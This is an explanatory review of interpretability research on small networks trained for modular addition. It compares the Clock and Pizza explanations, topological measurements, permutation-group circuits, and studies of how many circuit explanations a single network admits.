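Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released in 2023, one as a Pizza and one as a Clock. They took one frequency from each, 17 from the Pizza and 21 from the Clock, and applied principal component analysis to the neurons' inputs. In both networks, the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance, as they did in a sum network. In a concatenation network, four components explained about 25% each, as the theorem predicts for a torus with unrelated shifts.

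Two components would also be enough for an ideal Clock, because all its neurons' inputs depend only on cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)). In a plot of those components, an ideal Clock's 3,481 input pairs would collapse onto 59 points on a circle, but in the released Clock network they fill a disc, as they do in the Pizza network.

This result is hard to reconcile with the 2023 description, in which attention multiplies the inputs before they reach the neurons. Zhong and colleagues had already found a wide network with learned attention that behaves like a Pizza, so a disc under learned attention was not new. But this disc appears in a network that they had classified as a Clock. Differences in training can't explain it, since they trained the network themselves. However, the result covers only one frequency in one network, which the paper identifies by its file name without saying whether it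 is Model B.

The researchers also added up the outputs of all neurons for each frequency. In the sum network and both released networks, the total was largest when a and b were equal and fell as they moved apart. In the concatenation network, the total was nearly the same for every pair. For neurons with equal, evenly spread shifts, the total is proportional to |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|, the factor that distinguishes a Pizza's logits from a Clock's.

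A pattern in the unweighted sum of the Clock network's neurons need not appear in its logits, because the network weights the neurons unequally before combining them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer that the logits must also depend on a−b from the fact that the later weights are the same for every input. In Model B, a−b can account for at most 28% of the variance in the correct logits.

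### What the last one per cent could do

If Model B's neurons also receive a disc, its accuracy on an isolated circle is hard to explain. That accuracy doesn't depend on a−b, yet a disc gives almost no signal when a and b are nearly opposite each other. Some other part of the computation must supply the signal in those cases.

A faint product of the two inputs would be enough. Suppose each neuron also receives a wave in a+b that accounts for 1% of the variance of its input. That wave is 0.14 times as high as the wave in a or the wave in b. If its shift is the most helpful one and the neurons are evenly spread, the logit for c is approximately proportional to

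[0.21 |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| + 0.036] × cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

This is a Pizza logit plus a small Clock logit, so opposite inputs get about a seventh of the signal that equal inputs get, instead of none. Even when a disc explains 99% of the variance, the remaining 1% can therefore contain products that matter for opposite inputs, where the disc alone gives no signal.

No published experiment appears to show whether this happens in Model B. McCracken and colleagues replaced first-layer inputs with simple waves over a large range of training settings and kept perfect accuracy, so products aren't needed for correct answers when all the circles are present. Their test doesn't cover isolated circles, where Models A and B differed most clearly.

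### Where neurons respond most strongly

Two released networks are too few to show what training usually produces, so the researchers trained many more with one hidden layer. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that produces its strongest response. This pair lies on the diagonal a = b when the neuron's shifts are equal and away from it when they differ. They also used the centre of mass of each neuron's responses as a second estimate of the peak's position.

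The peaks lay exactly on the diagonal in sum networks. They spread slightly off it with constant attention and a little further with learned attention, while concatenation networks had peaks all over the grid. A plausible cause of the spread under constant attention is the skip connection, which gives b a second route to the neurons and so allows its shift to differ from a's.

The researchers compared these distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, as they did for gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. The last column compares only the peaks' distances from the diagonal:

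| Networks compared | Strongest response | Centre of mass | Distance from a = b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.071 |
| Sum and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 | 0.303 |
| Sum and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.069 | 0.389 |
| Learned attention and concatenation | 0.172 | 0.195 | 0.570 |
| Constant attention and concatenation | 0.199 | 0.213 | 0.632 |
| Sum and concatenation | 0.289 | 0.261 | 0.951 |

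Transformers with learned attention and those with constant attention are much closer to each other than either is to the other designs, but the paper reports statistically significant differences between them. In every column, learned attention is further from the sum networks and closer to the concatenation networks than constant attention is, as one would expect if learned attention makes unequal shifts slightly easier to learn.

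For the first two columns, the researchers drew 20,000 points from each distribution, an average of at least 28 neurons per network. The significance tests treat these neurons as independent, but neurons from one network share a training history, so the p-values are too small. This matters little for the large differences but more for the centre-of-mass comparison between the two kinds of transformer, where the p-value is 0.0084 before correction.

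A second concern is that the paper defines a peak by the ordinary labels of a and b, which don't follow the order of the numbers on the circle. Neighbouring numbers on the circle differ by 4 when k = 15 and by 20 when k = 3, so shifts that differ by one step would count as 4 or 20 apart. The last column measures differences between shifts only if the researchers relabelled the numbers first, as they did for their plots of individual networks.

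Some of the paper's figures also disagree:

| Quantity | One place in the paper | Another place |
|---|---|---|
| Constant against learned attention, strongest response | 0.0237 | 0.0338 |
| Constant against learned attention, centre of mass | 0.0181 | 0.0210 |
| Networks trained | 703 in all | 703 of each design |
| Neurons in the hidden layer | 1,024 | 512 |

None of these changes the order of the comparisons. But the amount of evidence depends on whether 703 is the total number of networks, which would mean about 176 of each design, or the number of each design, which would mean 2,812 in all.

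A more serious inconsistency concerns the sum networks. The results section treats them and both kinds of transformer as nearly the same. But the appendix, which compares the networks' gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, concludes that the transformers are far from the sum networks and so don't perform vector addition, the step that produces the disc. Both statements can be partly true, since a large discrepancy doesn't require a large difference between typical networks, but they can't both summarize how these networks work.

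### Counting holes

For networks with more than one layer, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared shapes by their Betti numbers. These count a shape's separate pieces, its loops and its enclosed hollows:

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Hollows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A torus has two loops, one around the ring and one around the tube. A network gives only separate points, so the researchers used persistent homology, which connects points within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and counts the holes that last.

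Researchers trained 100 networks of each design at depths of one, two and three layers. In the first layer, sum networks and both kinds of transformer mostly had discs, and concatenation networks had tori. From the second layer on, the sum networks and transformers had either a disc or a circle. The concatenation networks went straight from the torus to the circle.

These counts are evidence against an ideal Clock, which would show a circle in the first layer. The disc is also an awkward intermediate step because the answers lie on a circle, and pairs close to the disc's centre can have any sum. No continuous rule can therefore take the whole disc to the right places on that circle. The torus doesn't have this problem. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the concatenation network as more efficient because it can get from torus to circle after a single nonlinear step.

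Counting holes is less reliable when the holes are small. The method sometimes found a disc in the logits where the researchers expected a ring, and in every case they checked by hand, it had missed a small hole. For an ideal Pizza with p = 59, the logits on a single circle form a ring whose inner radius is only 0.027 times its outer radius.

The results for the first layer have the same weakness. A faint wave in a+b separates the pairs that would otherwise meet at the disc's centre, which turns the disc into a Möbius band, a strip joined to itself after a half-twist. The band has one loop, like a circle, but if the wave accounts for 1% of the variance, the loop's radius is only 7% of the disc's. Persistent homology could easily mistake this band for a plain disc, so these results can't rule out the small products that might separate learned from constant attention.

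### How much a shared torus explains

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the two shapes. They propose that all four designs approximate the same map from a torus to a circle and differ only in the intermediate steps. If a is at (x₁, x₂) and b at (x₃, x₄), the map is

(x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃).

These are the angle-sum identities, so this is the same multiplication the Clock performs. Any network that places each input on a circle starts from a torus, and any network that gives the right answers has to distinguish the 59 sums. A real Clock would fit the proposal perfectly. The shared start and end are therefore weak evidence about whether two networks use the same method. Zhong and colleagues used the intermediate steps to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza.

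The paper's suggestion that networks learn either a universal shape or a linear projection of it has a similar limitation. With circular embeddings, a sum or concatenation network must produce one of the two before the ReLU, because everything up to that point is a weighted sum. The same holds for constant attention. Only learned attention could produce a different shape, by multiplying the inputs, so networks that use it provide nearly all the support for the suggestion.

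Later work relies on the map without testing this point. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* uses it to predict which small changes to an embedding make a network answer wrongly. The paper divides each change into a part that moves a number around its circles and a part that changes its distance from the centre. It finds that successful attacks concentrate on the frequencies the network uses, and that an attack on one network is more likely to work on another if the two share frequencies. These results confirm that the circles matter, but they don't help to decide between Clock and Pizza, since networks of either kind with the same frequencies would be open to the same kind of attack.

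The strength of the claim also varies between versions. In *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues called Clock and Pizza circuits equivalent without qualification. The December paper's abstract and the 2026 ICLR version by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues keep that wording, but the heading of the December paper's main results uses "nearly the same", which is closer to what the measurements support.

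### Products under learned attention

The few first-layer neurons that also receive a wave in a+b produce faint patches away from the diagonal in the December paper's plot of total responses. The patches appear only for transformers with learned attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain that attention is too weak a nonlinearity to give every neuron a product.

This explanation is plausible because, in the network where Nanda and colleagues first identified the Clock, the main wave in the attention weights moved them by less than 0.3 for each input. If a head carries vectors of the same frequency as that wave, and we ignore the smaller sine term in the weights, the product makes up about 12% of the variance in the head's output, compared with 82% for the plain sum of the two embeddings. Several heads together could cancel the plain sum and leave mostly products, but only if training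 set their weights to do so.

The size of the effect across many networks is less certain. An unsigned online summary of the ICLR paper by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues lists average similarity scores between the first layer and each ideal shape, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Design | Disc | Torus | Clock's circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.998 | 0.706 | about 0 |
| Constant attention | 0.988 | 0.699 | about 0 |
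| Learned attention | 0.974 | 0.689 | 0.012 |
| Concatenation | 0.707 | 0.994 | about 0 |

These numbers are second-hand but consistent with the theorem. A perfect disc should score 0.707 against the torus, because it occupies two of the torus's four dimensions. The 0.012 for learned attention corresponds to products making up about 1% of the variance, as assumed in the calculation above. The 0.974 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a first layer with a fifth of its variance outside the disc's plane, spread over two other directions, would still score 0.97.

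The newly trained networks also differ from those of 2023 in ways that could affect how many products they learn. They were trained on 90% of the pairs instead of 80%, in small batches, and with Adam instead of AdamW. Their hidden layer may also be larger, since the paper gives both 512 and 1,024 neurons, while Models A and B have 512. Weight decay was 2 in 2023 and at most 0.000025 in the new transformers, although the numbers aren't directly comparable because Adam and AdamW apply it differently. The released Clock network doesn't have these differences, but it is only one network.

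Other transformers give mixed evidence on whether attention multiplies. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a two-layer transformer that adds numbers given either directly or through variables. In the second layer, attention at the equals sign picks out the numbers to be added. The addition happens afterwards, in the head's linear map and the neuron layer. The paper therefore predicts that the neurons receive the simple form, which is one wave in each number, with separate shifts.

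*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* provides contrary evidence. In its image-generating transformer, products of the two inputs' waves are already present in the signal that reaches the feed-forward neurons, before they apply any nonlinearity. That signal is a weighted sum of the attention layer's output, so the neurons can't have created the products. The 2023 description of the Clock requires this order of steps. The design and task differ enough from those of the released Clock network that the result doesn't contradict the disc found there, but it is evidence against a general claim that training never produces a Clock.

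## What several solutions imply for claims about mechanism

In 2023, the Clock was an explanation of one network, Model B, and the Pizza was an explanation of another, Model A. By the end of 2025, they were also competing explanations of a single network, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had found the Pizza's disc in a network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the Clock.

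Different networks may solve the same task in different ways. A separate problem is that several explanations may fit the same network. Training more networks shows how often each solution occurs, but it can't show which explanation of a particular network is right. Determining that requires a measurement for which the explanations predict different results.

The dispute over modular addition involves both problems. No one disputes that constant attention is unable to multiply the inputs, so Model A can't be a Clock in the 2023 sense. The disagreement is about whether networks with learned attention do something different from Model A or only look different on the 2023 tests.

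### What universality could mean

Universality is the hypothesis that networks trained on similar data form similar internal mechanisms. If it holds, an explanation of one network applies to many others. McCracken and colleagues point out that researchers rarely say what "similar" means. Two networks could share the features they represent, the roles of their neurons and circuits, or their overall algorithm, and sharing one of these doesn't guarantee sharing the others.

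Given their results, Zhong and colleagues no longer expect a single algorithm to explain how networks solve a task. They want to map which algorithm appears under which settings, much as a phase diagram shows whether water is solid, liquid or gas at each temperature and pressure. Their plots of attention rate against width are a small map of this kind for one task. They say larger maps are hard to make because researchers have no systematic way to find and interpret unfamiliar algorithms, or to separate several that run side by side.

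McCracken and colleagues argue that universality holds at a more abstract level. They say the circuits may differ, but every network combines several circles whose neurons respond to approximate cosets.

The strength of the claim that networks share a strategy depends on the level at which the strategy is described. The paper calls the strategy an algorithm, but an appendix places it at Marr's computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves rather than the steps it takes. If the strategy belongs at that level, the Clock and the Pizza could both carry it out and still be different algorithms.

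Structurally different circuits can implement the same computation in language models too, according to *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026). It reports that Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026) found such circuits when they varied the inputs while keeping the task fixed. A researcher who compared only the circuits would have counted several mechanisms.

### The count depends on what one compares

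The number of algorithms for modular addition changes with the measurement:

| What one compares | Which networks belong together |
|---|---|
| Answers | All of them |
| Logits for the correct answer | Model A with sum networks, Model B with concatenation networks |
| Inputs to the first-layer neurons | The released Pizza, the released Clock and sum networks, with concatenation networks apart |
| Individual weights | None |

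Two of the rows each divide the networks into two groups, but the groups differ. A Clock network resembles a concatenation network in its logits and a Pizza network in its neurons' inputs. If one row were just a more detailed version of the other, it could split the other's groups but not regroup their members. The measurements pick out different properties, so choosing a level of abstraction doesn't settle the dispute.

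This can happen because the steps between a neuron's input and the logits affect what the logits look like. Unequal shifts, a weak product or an accompanying pizza can each make the logits look more like a Clock's.

The last row makes every network unique, even when the design stays the same. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, lists the main frequencies of four networks trained on addition modulo 113:

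| Random seed | Main frequencies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 |

Only one frequency, 56, appears in two networks. In each network, a sum of cosines at that network's frequencies explains 95% to 98% of the variation in the logits. Whether this evidence supports universality depends on whether universality requires the same frequencies in every run or only the same formula.

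### The same dispute about permutations

A similar disagreement arose over networks that combine permutations. A permutation of five items is one of the 120 ways to order them, and it can also be an instruction for reordering a list. For example, (3, 1, 4, 5, 2) means "take the third item, then the first, fourth, fifth and second". Applying it to (2, 4, 5, 1, 3) gives (5, 2, 1, 3, 4).

The 120 permutations form a group under this operation, called S₅. The numbers modulo p also form a group under addition, so both tasks involve combining two elements of a group, although in S₅ the order of the two inputs matters.

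Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for all such groups. It gives each element a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements produces the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrix for a is a rotation by the angle w_k a. Multiplying two rotations adds their angles, so here the algorithm is the Clock. For S₅, one suitable set consists of 4 × 4 matrices.

The fit was much weaker for permutations. In one S₅ network, the formula explained over 99.9% of the variation in the embedding and output weights but only 59% of the variation in the logits. The weights clearly contained the matrices, but much of how the network used them remained unexplained.

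*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the set-up for permutations of five and six items and came to a different conclusion. It found that almost every neuron took only a few values, each shared by a whole coset of permutations. One such coset contains the 24 permutations of five items that put 5 in first place.

Suppose a neuron has to detect whether the combined permutation starts with 5. This happens exactly when the first entry of the left permutation equals the place that 5 occupies in the right one. The neuron can give these two numbers opposite values:

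| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if it is the first entry on the left | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value if it is the place of 5 on the right | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In the example, the left permutation starts with 3 and the right one has 5 in third place. Both values are 0, so their sum is 0, and the result starts with 5. Any mismatch gives a nonzero sum.

A single ReLU outputs zero whether the total is negative or zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Together the two neurons compute the absolute value of the total, as paired ReLUs do in the Pizza algorithm. There are 25 tests of this kind, one for each combination of item and place, and their results identify the permutation.

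Stander and colleagues presented this as a different algorithm for the same problem. They report that it took a lot of work to understand why the two analyses differed, and they warn that it is very hard to reach confident conclusions even in a setting this simple.

### A joint account, tested by what it can prove

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier papers had missed. Each of the 4 × 4 matrices for S₅ rearranges the same five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The equivalent for four items is easier to picture, because the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron and each matrix rearranges those corners.

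Both descriptions fit because a neuron's weight for a permutation x is the dot product of a fixed vector with one of the five vectors, and x determines which one. The weight therefore comes from the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It also takes at most five values, because it is the same for all 24 permutations in each of the cosets that Stander and colleagues had observed.

In the joint account, the logit for a candidate z depends on the inputs x and y only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes x. For modular addition this expression is c − a − b, and the Clock's logits also depend only on c − a − b. But the networks that Wu and colleagues studied have no attention, so they produce such logits without multiplying the inputs before the neurons, as concatenation networks for modular addition do.

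Wu and colleagues compared explanations by how strong a guarantee each one helps to prove about a network's accuracy. Their program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and computes how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the others. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones. If the difference is too small to change which logit is largest, this proves that the real network answers correctly. The guarantee is valid even if the explanation is wrong, though it will be weak.

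| Basis of the guarantee | Result for S₅ |
|---|---|
| Trying all 14,400 pairs | Exact accuracy, but slow |
| Joint account | At least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, 3 times as fast |
| Either earlier explanation alone | No useful guarantee |

The test improves on fitting formulas because a proof has to allow for errors on the inputs that matter, which a good fit can hide. But a poor guarantee may mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the proof uses loose estimates, as it did for Yip and colleagues. The other 55% of the networks could therefore work differently, or they could work the same way with more noise than the proof tolerates. Similarly, the failure to get a guarantee from the earlier explanations is evidence that they are incomplete, but it doesn't show that their observations were mistaken.

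McCracken and colleagues treat the coset result as refuting the matrix account. They conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets, but their experiments cover only modular addition. The joint account, which they don't cite, gives a reason to doubt that one description had to replace the other.

Nobody appears to have used this test to compare the competing interpretations of the released Clock network. A program that assumes simple neurons should give different guarantees for that network than one that assumes attention does the multiplication.

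### Many explanations of one tiny network

In the permutation dispute, two explanations turned out to describe parts of the same structure. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for truly incompatible explanations. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanation "identifiable" if it is the only one that passes a given set of criteria.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. The network is small enough for a computer to enumerate its circuits. The researchers looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly by themselves, then listed the ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. In a separate search, they started from candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that hold each algorithm's intermediate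 values. A group counted only if changing its neurons affected the output exactly as the algorithm predicts.

| Search | Number found |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Readings in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches for two candidate algorithms | 159 |

The researchers tested only two algorithms in the last search, although they counted 56 logic formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement.

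Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off at about four gates.

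Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts don't carry over directly to modular addition. XOR has four possible inputs and a yes-or-no answer, so an explanation has few outputs to match. An explanation of a network with p = 59 has to account for 205,379 logits, and only a few serious candidates have emerged. The counts also treat the same algorithm as a separate explanation when it is assigned to different neurons. Two researchers who agreed that a network uses the Pizza algorithm would still count as disagreeing if they assigned its steps to different neurons.

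The criteria for accepting a circuit matter more than the number of circuits found. The circuit search accepts any circuit that gives the right answers, and by that criterion alone the Clock and the Pizza would both be valid explanations of Model A and of Model B. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them by examining logits, gradients and isolated circles.

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that it doesn't matter if several explanations pass the same tests, because an explanation only has to predict a network's behaviour or help someone control it. This is reasonable if the explanations agree about whatever one wants to predict. Both the Clock and the Pizza predict that deleting the main frequencies will ruin the network's accuracy. But only the Pizza predicts that a network with one circle left will fail at particular values of a−b, so anyone who wants to know which sums will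 fail has to choose between them.

### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers test for uniqueness in other ways. Mahale varied the analysis rather than the network. The study used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and a standard task in which a sentence names two people and repeats one name, and the model must supply the other. Automated tools can find a circuit for such a task, but the analyst has to make choices such as how to disable a component, how to score the effect, and how many connections to keep.

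The study ran 15,840 combinations of such choices, all taken from published code. Of these, 7,561 selected a circuit, which the study turned into a standard statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. The rest selected no circuit, so they produced no statement.

| Comparison | Share of pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same scoring method | 59.4% |
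| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

The most common statement, at 41% of the total, was that the behaviour is in the early layers. The second most common, at 28%, was that it is in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

This failure differs from the one in the XOR network, where every circuit was perfect. The GPT-2 circuits got between 51% and 95% of the examples right, depending on their size, and a third of them had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. Many were therefore poor explanations rather than equally good alternatives. The study shows that a published circuit can depend heavily on the analyst's choices, but it does not show that GPT-2 has thousands of valid mechanisms. It is also a single-author preprint about one model and one task.

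*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a common kind of demonstration, in which changing a group of neurons changes a model's answer. It uses two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar.

For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the simpler question about the main character. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group:

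| Model | Questions where the full group changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions where separate subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model only slightly preferred the correct answer. They occurred for 13 of the 15 questions where the preference was small and 4 of the 13 where it was larger, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data.

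Two subsets of neurons that can each change an answer aren't necessarily two mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so any subset with a large enough total effect can change the answer when the decision is close. Model A's circles also add their logits, and nobody would call each combination of circles a new algorithm. The study is therefore weak evidence that these models compute the answer in several ways, but better evidence that a group of neurons that changes an answer may include many that aren't necessary for the change.

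Another experiment in the same paper shows that a standard control, comparison with random neurons, can mislead. In a smaller Qwen model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the lead of the correct answer by 27% on questions about capital cities, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also changed almost nothing. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, with no sign of information about any particular city.

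Yavuz also cites Chen and colleagues (2026), who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models. All the circuits were sparse and reproduced the model's behaviour, and in one of them no single connection was indispensable.

### What a careful claim includes

A claim that a network uses a certain algorithm should specify the level of description. Much of the argument over modular addition arose because papers used the names "Clock" and "Pizza" at different levels.

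A claim about networks in general needs evidence from networks trained with several random seeds and more than one architecture. The disc in one released Clock network is not enough on its own. Without attention-free networks for comparison, researchers could easily have attributed the effects of unequal shifts to attention.

The share of networks that a result leaves out also matters. Zhong and colleagues' comparison of Clocks and Pizzas covers only about a third of their one-layer transformers, and Wu and colleagues obtained a strong guarantee for fewer than half of their networks. These figures are more useful than a single well-chosen example, even though they make the results look less tidy. Mahale proposes a similar figure for automated circuit searches, the share of defensible analysis choices that lead to the same claim.

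Most importantly, the evidence should include a test for which the rival explanations predict different results. A good fit to the Clock formula isn't enough, because a Pizza's logits also fit it fairly well. For the released Clock network, one could keep a single circle, delete any wave in a+b from the first-layer neurons' inputs, and measure the accuracy again. If the network depends on multiplication by attention, accuracy should fall at every value of a−b. If it works from midpoints, accuracy should barely change. If it starts to fail only on pairs that are nearly opposite on the circle, the network uses both methods.

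Studying one network closely is still worthwhile. The deletions by Nanda and colleagues established which directions their network needs, and a guarantee of accuracy is valid for the network it describes, even if other networks work differently. One network can also refute a universal claim. Model A solves the task without learned attention, so the task can't require multiplication by attention.

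But a sound result about one network covers only what the experiment tested. Those deletions show that the network uses the summed angle, but they don't show which component computed it.
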